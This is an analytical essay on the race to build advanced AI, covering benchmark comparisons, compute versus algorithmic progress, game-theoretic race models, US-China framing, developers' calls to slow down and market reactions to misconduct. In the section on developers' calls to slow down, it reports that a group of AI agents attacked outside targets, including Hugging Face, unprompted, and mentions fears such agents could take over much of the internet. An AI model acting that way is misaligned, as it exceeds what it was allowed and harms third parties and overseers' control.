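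In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how models perform on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading models carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. The result suits the three researchers' long-held view that society will absorb AI more slowly than its developers predict. But they also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

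METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, found something similar. It is known for measuring a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using a new test suite, which includes much longer tasks and more tasks that call for judgement.

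Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate the institute.

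People have to grade open-ended work, so these tests are small and partly subjective. Their results also go out of date quickly because the field moves fast. According to Mantell and Stewart, in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But each run is clearly won or lost, so this is further evidence of progress on checkable tasks. Astra's near-perfect score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how well it would plan a research programme.

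### More computing power or better ideas

Secrecy about training matters most for the third assumption, that a method which produced one good model will go on producing better ones. A developer can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding a better way to use the power it has, which Ritchie calls know-how. In the December 2026 analysis she published with colleagues at *Our World in Data*, she explains that the two imply different speeds of progress. More computing power requires chip factories, data centres and larger electricity grids, which take time to build. Know-how has far fewer such limits, so if it is the main cause of improvement, AI could advance much faster.

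Suppose a new model improves on the last one by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If the developer got that improvement by using ten times as much compute, another of the same size would take another tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years). Few companies could keep up that pace, because new computing capacity worldwide is growing by a factor of only about 2.5 a year.

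Suppose the developer used no more compute than before and got the whole improvement from a better method. Its next improvement could come within months if its researchers have another good idea, or take years if the method was a trick that works only once.

The two developers would have equally good models but very different prospects, and an outsider could not tell them apart without knowing the training compute. Researchers at Epoch estimate it indirectly, but Ritchie says their figures can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, more than enough to hide a tenfold increase. They cannot produce an estimate for half of all models, including almost every leading model of the past year. Estimates of a company's total computing power don't show how much went into training a particular model. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, and the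 research half covers much more than the training of one model.

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had already asked developers to publish these figures so that others could separate the effects of scale from those of new algorithms. One of Ritchie's readers objected that companies count calculations differently, so their numbers might not be comparable. But the differences would have to be enormous to make published figures as unreliable as the current estimates. A more serious obstacle is that competitors could also use the figures to tell whether a developer had found a more efficient method, which gives developers a commercial reason to withhold them.

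Distillation is a third possible source of improvement. A student model's scores partly reflect the progress of the company that trained its teacher, so they are poor evidence of what the student's developer could achieve alone.

#### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers could share a different figure, perplexity, to coordinate a slowdown in AI development (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Because perplexity reflects pretraining directly, it could reveal an improvement in the underlying model before benchmark scores do.

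OpenAI's perplexity figures recently improved faster than their previous trend, while two broad capability indices, including Epoch's, stayed on theirs. METR's researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model could predict text much better but get less out of a long chain of reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. If it is right, a developer can make a large advance in pretraining that a comparison of benchmark scores would miss, and this may already have happened.

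#### AI that speeds up research

Know-how could also grow faster if AI helps to produce it. Newsroom America reported that a METR study of November 2026 suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's next models could improve faster than its past ones did. But the published version was heavily redacted, so outsiders can't judge how METR reached the figure. Stewart describes an Epoch benchmark that tests whether AI can automate AI research, and the answer was "not yet". The two findings are compatible, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

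### Who is ahead

A developer with a strong model and a promising method leads only if its rivals have neither. People usually check this by comparing released models, but the best comparisons disagree. The table compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released a few days earlier. The figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Artificial Analysis and OpenAI's announcement.

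| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch's index for software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 41.4% | 31.4% |

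Epoch's index and Artificial Analysis's index each combine many benchmarks into one score, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. After improving its statistical method in the autumn, Epoch gave a 99% probability that Astra was the more capable model. That probability depends on the assumption that Epoch's mix of benchmarks is the right measure of capability, which Artificial Analysis's opposite ranking gives reason to doubt. To its credit, OpenAI published launch tables that include several tests on which Astra lost.

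Anthropic took the lead on Epoch's index in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and Astra 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much better, and a small gain on a benchmark may be a large improvement in practice, or the reverse. For the same reason, no score can show how much of the distance to AGI a developer has covered.

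A lead is more naturally measured in time than in points. According to Mozilla, eight points on Epoch's index have corresponded to about four months of progress, or two points a month. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra, so at that rate an ordinary model released on the same date would have scored four or five points higher than Astra. Release dates could therefore explain most of Anthropic's lead. However, Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend set by earlier reasoning models, so it may be more than an ordinary step forward.

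Google was also close behind. In October its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, the closest Google had been to the top since February. Developers rank differently again by total computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most at the end of 2025.

#### Open and closed models

The gap between closed models and those with downloadable weights also depends on the measure. On 1 September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and five behind on Epoch's. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, used METR's data to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. The time horizon of closed models has doubled about every 5.5 months, so that lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). In cybersecurity, Epoch found a larger gap of six to seven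 months.

#### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these estimates compare released models, so they leave out the stronger ones that developers have not released. Five days after Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased, more powerful model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

Different release habits can also distort the gaps. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while an open developer finishes an equally good one in July and releases it immediately. The open developer is three months behind by release date but six months behind by completion date.

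Distillation can make a follower look closer to AGI than it is. A company that trains on the leader's outputs may stay only a few months behind for years without being able to overtake it, because it needs the leader's next model to make its own. On the other hand, an advance that others can copy within months is worth less to the leader. Outsiders who don't know whose outputs a model was trained on can't tell whether a small gap means that two developers are equally inventive.

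### What a poor release shows

People also read too much into weak models. On the day OpenAI presented Astra as a new generation of intelligence, Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as its predecessor, Sol, and found that it cost 75% more per task. The same tests showed that Astra's rate of false answers on a knowledge benchmark had fallen from 92% to 51%, and that it needed only a third as much text to do coding tasks. These gains didn't raise the overall score because Astra did worse on other tests, including customer support and reading long documents. Someone looking only at that score might have concluded that OpenAI had stalled.

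A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one. Success on a fresh, difficult problem under fair conditions means the model can solve it, but failure may be due to the test setup rather than a lack of ability, as the 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 shows. The developer may also have tuned the model for low cost, as OpenAI did with the public version of o3, or may be keeping a better model for its own use.

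A poor release is some evidence about the developer. Companies want to sell the best product they can, so one that releases a weak flagship probably had nothing better that was safe and affordable enough to sell at the time. Several flagships in a row that did poorly on different tests run by different people would be good evidence that a developer had fallen behind. A single weak flagship is a poor guide to where the developer will be a year later. Llama 4 was a disappointment for Meta in April 2025, but seventeen months later the company's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

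## How does fear of losing the race change judgements about whom to trust?

People who follow the AI race often fear that the wrong developer will win. That fear can affect how they treat a particular developer in two ways, only one of which is reasonable.

Fear of losing the race can change how much trust people need before they back a developer, whether by buying its products, investing in it or supporting the laws it wants. That is a judgement about stakes, like a passenger's decision to leave a sinking ship in a lifeboat he would otherwise have refused to board. Fear can also change how trustworthy people believe the developer is. This is a mistake, because the sinking of the ship doesn't make the lifeboat any safer. A Chinese company is just as likely to release a strong new model if OpenAI is honest as if it isn't, so news of such a release shouldn't change an observer's opinion of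 OpenAI's honesty.

If anything, a close rival is a reason to rely on a developer's word a little less, because it strengthens the incentive to mislead that Romer described.

### The argument from the worse rival

People who want a flawed developer to lead often argue that somebody will build AGI anyway, and that a less trustworthy developer will get there first if this one holds back. The argument helped create OpenAI, influenced Anthropic, and has shaped American policy towards China.

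In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. In 2016 Musk wrote in another email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Both emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

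The same emails show that the argument can be used against the people who make it. Fear of DeepMind had brought together OpenAI founders Musk, Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, but it gave them no reason to trust one another. In September 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. They wrote that they shared that fear, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

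Anthropic began in 2021, when researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress left to start their own company, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives a somewhat different argument for its existence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how they build it, and a careful company can raise the others' standards. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

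This is a better argument than simply wanting to win, because it could work even if Anthropic never led. But Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's good practices also comes mostly from him.

In American politics, the feared rival is China rather than DeepMind. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies have also applied the argument to training practices. *Against racing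 to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt America's chances against China.

### When backing the better developer makes things worse

Backing a developer can make it more likely to win the race, but it can also speed up other developers. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare.

An observer thinks a developer is 50% likely to be trustworthy. If the developer builds AGI first, the chance of disaster is 10% if it is trustworthy and 50% if it isn't, which averages to 30%. If its only rival wins, the chance is 50%. The observer's backing would raise the developer's chance of winning from 40% to 60%.

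| | Rival's risk is 50% | Rival's risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without backing | 42% | 60% |
| With backing, if nobody speeds up | 38% | 50% |
| With backing, if the faster race adds 5 points of risk | 43% | 55% |

If nobody speeds up, backing the developer lowers the risk in both columns. But if backing it speeds up the race, and the lost time for safety adds five points of risk, then backing the developer against the first rival does slightly more harm than good. Backing helps only when the increase in the developer's chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in risk between the two developers, is larger than the risk added by the faster race. Here, backing raises the developer's chance of winning by 20 points, and its risk is 20 points lower than the rival's, so the benefit is 20% of 20, or 4 points, which is less than the 5 points of added risk.

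The example also shows that greater fear of a rival reduces how much the observer needs to trust the developer. Against the first rival, the observer should back the developer only if it is at least 62.5% likely to be trustworthy. The observer should back it against the second rival even if it is known to be untrustworthy, because it would still be enough of an improvement on that rival.

If the developer makes a false statement about its training, the observer's belief that it is trustworthy falls from 50% to 14%, using the likelihood ratio of 6 from the earlier example. The risk of disaster if the developer wins then rises to about 44%. An observer who fears the second rival should still back the developer, since doing so lowers the risk by about two points. A frightening rival is therefore very useful to a company with a poor record, because critics can be right about its dishonesty without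 changing whom the observer should back.

But the conclusion depends on the 80% estimate, and the people who supply such estimates often benefit from them. An observer should ask for evidence about the rival that is as good as the evidence about the developer. The example also leaves out any option that slows both down.

### How a race wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

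A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. This is the most extreme form of the argument from the worse rival.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader's safety (its chance of avoiding disaster) is *s*, the follower must set its own safety at least Δ lower to overtake, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to cut its safety to Δ/*e* to deter the follower. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it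 can take every precaution.

The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from abandoning safety altogether.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
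| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, but in this case extra teams make it much more dangerous. That is a problem for the argument that one should build general intelligence before a worse rival does, which has repeatedly led people to found another company. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared DeepMind, then started xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI.

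More surprisingly, the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than capability.

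#### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. Two states compete, and one with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and about 95% of the time if *m* is 6.

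They found that public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, where enmity was 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. In a less decisive race, sacrificing safety adds too little to a state's chance of winning to be worthwhile. It was never more dangerous for states to know nobody's capability, including their own, than to know only their own.

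Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge can also set off a race, as it did in 1957 when the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them whether secrecy or public knowledge leads to a race more often.

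Nobody has measured how much a lead in the race to AGI determines who wins. If progress comes mainly from applying more computing power to known methods, small leads may be hard to overcome, and publishing capabilities could be dangerous. If progress depends on unpredictable new ideas, luck matters more and openness looks safer. Both accounts also assume that the race ends at a single point, which may not be true of AGI.

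### Openness about capabilities and openness about safety

These results don't justify every kind of secrecy. In the models of the race, the dangerous information is how capable each team is. Publishing a new training method or the computing power behind an AI system could reveal that to rivals. Publishing who has the authority to stop a release, how long the testers had, or whether the company followed its own rules would reveal much less. Some facts fall into both categories, such as a test result showing that an AI system can carry out a cyberattack. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capabilities makes it harder to build trust, and so to reach an agreement that would end the race.

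There is some experimental evidence that seeing a rival behave safely helps. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

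The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's behaviour did. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds rose slightly with a larger lead. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so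 the experiment needs repeating. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm people who had no part in the race.

If developers respond to what they see rivals do, a company that hides its good safety practices loses a chance to encourage rivals to adopt them, and a visibly careless company may make its rivals careless too.

### Does talk of a race change public opinion?

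There is little experimental evidence on how framing AI development as a race affects the public. The most relevant study, described in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, is part of a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. The first article quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

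Participants then rated two statements, one supporting more military investment in AI and one supporting cooperation with China. Only the Musk article clearly changed their answers, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The appeal to stay ahead of China had little effect. The Hawking article gave a similar warning without the same result, so the Musk article's effect may have depended on the wording or the speaker.

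The experiment can't show the effect of race framing compared with none, because all participants, including those given no article, first read that an AI arms race was beginning. It also didn't measure views on regulation, disclosure by companies or trust in any particular developer. No published experiment appears to test whether mentioning China makes people more willing to trust a developer such as OpenAI or to excuse its secrecy.

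Ordinary polls show what people prefer when a pollster describes the trade-off to them. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 wanted stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. Most voters in an earlier poll by the same firm supported keeping America's lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22% of 3,488 adults thought American leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important. Many people evidently want both safety and the lead, but put safety first when they have to choose.

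The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight among 1,007 likely voters ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The lowest figure was for national-security testing, which 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported. The questions described different policies, so these differences can't be attributed to wording alone. The institute also tested the same proposal, a ban on local data centres, against two alternatives. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with safeguards. These two questions weren't about China, but they show how much an answer can depend on the alternative offered, and the argument from the worse rival relies on a frightening alternative.

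### Is there a race with China?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed. It could discourage the cooperation and careful thought that safety requires, and start a real race by persuading each side that the other was already racing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, calling the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He wrote that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies, and that many people promoting the China story stood to gain from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the related criticism that officials and companies in both countries use national security to argue against regulation.

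There is good evidence for part of this. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single project. But the article draws on a paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for his view. It also acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

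Defenders of race framing don't need to show that Beijing has declared a race. In an essay reported by Axios in January 2026, Amodei described China as second only to the United States in AI, the country most likely to overtake it, and an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. Such a government could misuse powerful AI even if it had acquired it while pursuing economic growth. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so the worry is plausible. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, put the argument bluntly in September, as Axios reported. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause."

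Bessent's prediction about China could be wrong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state's choice and finds that a moratorium is in the state's own interest if it thinks losing control of AI would be harmful enough. China could therefore have a selfish reason to agree to one, though the model doesn't show that it would. According to Amodei, the US and Chinese governments had at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents by late 2026.

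Even if the defenders are right about China, their argument supports American developers only as a group. It gives no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, or to excuse any of them for hiding how they train and test their models. Amodei himself ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

### The developers' calls to slow down

In September 2026, several people inside the leading companies said the race had become too fast. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment (making a model do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him.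 Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that would solve the problem for superintelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

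The first step in Amodei's plan is to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic has promised to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, and hardest, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Although Amodei wants to slow the race, in his November essay he still rejected a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is also the argument that justifies taking part in the race.

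These calls do not by themselves show that the people who made them can be trusted. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, so an untrustworthy leader might have made the same proposal. Altman and Musk also responded favourably, and their companies had less to gain from preserving Anthropic's lead, but they gave up nothing by expressing support. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Coxon gave up his job, which is more convincing evidence that he meant what he said.

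Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A sincere company might choose the shorter wait because it fears falling behind rivals that don't wait at all, while an insincere one might choose it because 14 days barely slows it down. If legislators consider requiring the longer wait of every developer, Anthropic's lobbying will help show which explanation is right.

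## Do investors, customers and users punish secrecy or dishonesty?

If developers lost money whenever they misled people, they would have a financial reason to be honest. Research on other industries suggests that markets punish misconduct mainly when it hurts the people who do business with the company. There is little direct evidence about AI developers. A few experiments show what makes people rate an AI system as trustworthy, but most of the evidence about investors and customers comes from the timing of events, which can have several explanations.

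### What misconduct costs other companies

When a regulator announces that a company has broken the rules, the company's market value often falls by more than the fine. The extra fall is the reputational loss, which arises because investors expect customers, lenders and others to deal with the company on worse terms in future. This loss is hard to measure in the United States because news of a case can emerge over several years and private lawsuits often follow.

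*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017) relies on an unusual British practice. From 2001 to January 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally disclosed an investigation only when it was over, announcing the misconduct and the penalty together. British investors also hardly ever sued, so a single announcement gave the market nearly all the news at once.

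The researchers started with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, or something else had happened to the company at the same time, which left 40. For each company, they estimated how its shares usually moved with the market and compared this with how they moved in the three days around the announcement. For example, if a share usually falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%, but falls 3% this time, the abnormal fall is 1.8%. Subtracting the fine and any compensation leaves the reputational loss.

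| Average, as a share of the company's value | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed (26) | Outsiders harmed (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 1.41% | 2.31% | none |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. It came entirely from cases that harmed customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable financial products or telling shareholders important news late. In cases that harmed outsiders, such as a bank failing to guard against money laundering, share prices did not fall, even though the average fine was larger. They rose slightly, but the rise was within the range of chance.

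This is fairly good causal evidence that the announcements lowered share prices, because the researchers removed cases with obvious competing news. The difference between the two kinds of victim is less certain, since only 14 cases involved outsiders and the offences differed in other ways. Armour and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that investors were only writing off the profits from the forbidden activity. Losses were no larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable, which counts against that explanation.

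Most of the companies were financial firms, which depend heavily on trust, and a regulator had established the misconduct in every case. Suspicion alone might cost a company much less. Larger companies also lost a smaller proportion of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them.

### What this predicts for AI developers

Most authors whose books a developer copies without permission are outsiders in this sense, so the study predicts little damage to the developer's reputation. Misleading a business that pays for a model because of an exaggerated benchmark score should do more damage, because that business is a customer.

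Anthropic's use of pirate libraries fits the first prediction. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025. In June, Judge Alsup's ruling described the millions of pirated books it had downloaded. In early September, Anthropic announced new funding at a valuation of $183 billion, the same week it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Its revenue was growing very fast, which probably explains the rise. The revelations may have lowered the valuation, but any effect was small compared with that of the revenue growth.

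The second prediction has not been well tested. No regulator has found that a leading developer deceived its customers about a benchmark. Unlike pension buyers, customers can also protect themselves from an inflated score by trying the model on their own work for a few dollars and switching to another if it disappoints.

If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the victims would have no contract with the model's developer. The British cases suggest that investors might then punish a false safety claim very little unless a court or regulator made the developer pay. The law can make investors bear the cost of harm to outsiders, as Anthropic's settlement with authors did, but that is a direct cost rather than a reputational loss.

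### DeepSeek's training cost and Nvidia's shares

The best-known market reaction to a claim about training came in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes two claims that circulated with it: that R1 was nearly as capable as the best American models, and that it had cost far less to train.

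DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out earlier research and experiments. A widely cited estimate for GPT-4 was about $79 million. If future leading models cost about as little as DeepSeek's figure suggested, developers might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. The company lost about $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

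Investors could check some of DeepSeek's claims. Anyone could download R1, test it and see that DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of text) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. But the estimate of the training cost came mostly from DeepSeek, and later analyses cast doubt on it. Investors appear to have been willing to act on an unverified claim about training from a company many of them had only just heard of.

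How much that claim contributed to the fall is uncertain. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure about a month earlier, in December 2024, and R1 had been available for a week. More people began paying attention during that week, and by 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store (*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, 2026). Investors may have reacted to the app's popularity, R1's low price, the training cost or each other's selling. It was also earnings season, and Taboga warns that his figures for share price changes are not estimates of causal effects.

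The fear about chip demand turned out to be wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. That doesn't show DeepSeek's figure was false, because cheaper AI can increase use enough to raise total demand for chips.

The fall in Nvidia's shares did not punish dishonesty either, because Nvidia had not misled anyone and DeepSeek had no publicly traded shares that could fall if its figure proved misleading. The episode shows that investors can move a great deal of money in response to a training claim before anyone verifies it, while the company that made the claim risks little.

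#### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also close to the best models of its day, but it was not especially cheap, and Moonshot made no comparable claim about training costs. Taboga found that the main American share indices fell about as much then as in January 2025, but the heaviest losses were elsewhere.

| Change in share price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
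|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese developers that compete directly with Moonshot. Investors seem to have treated R1 as news about the cost of making AI, and K3 as news about which companies could sell it. This is an interpretation, because renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares may also have affected the July figures.

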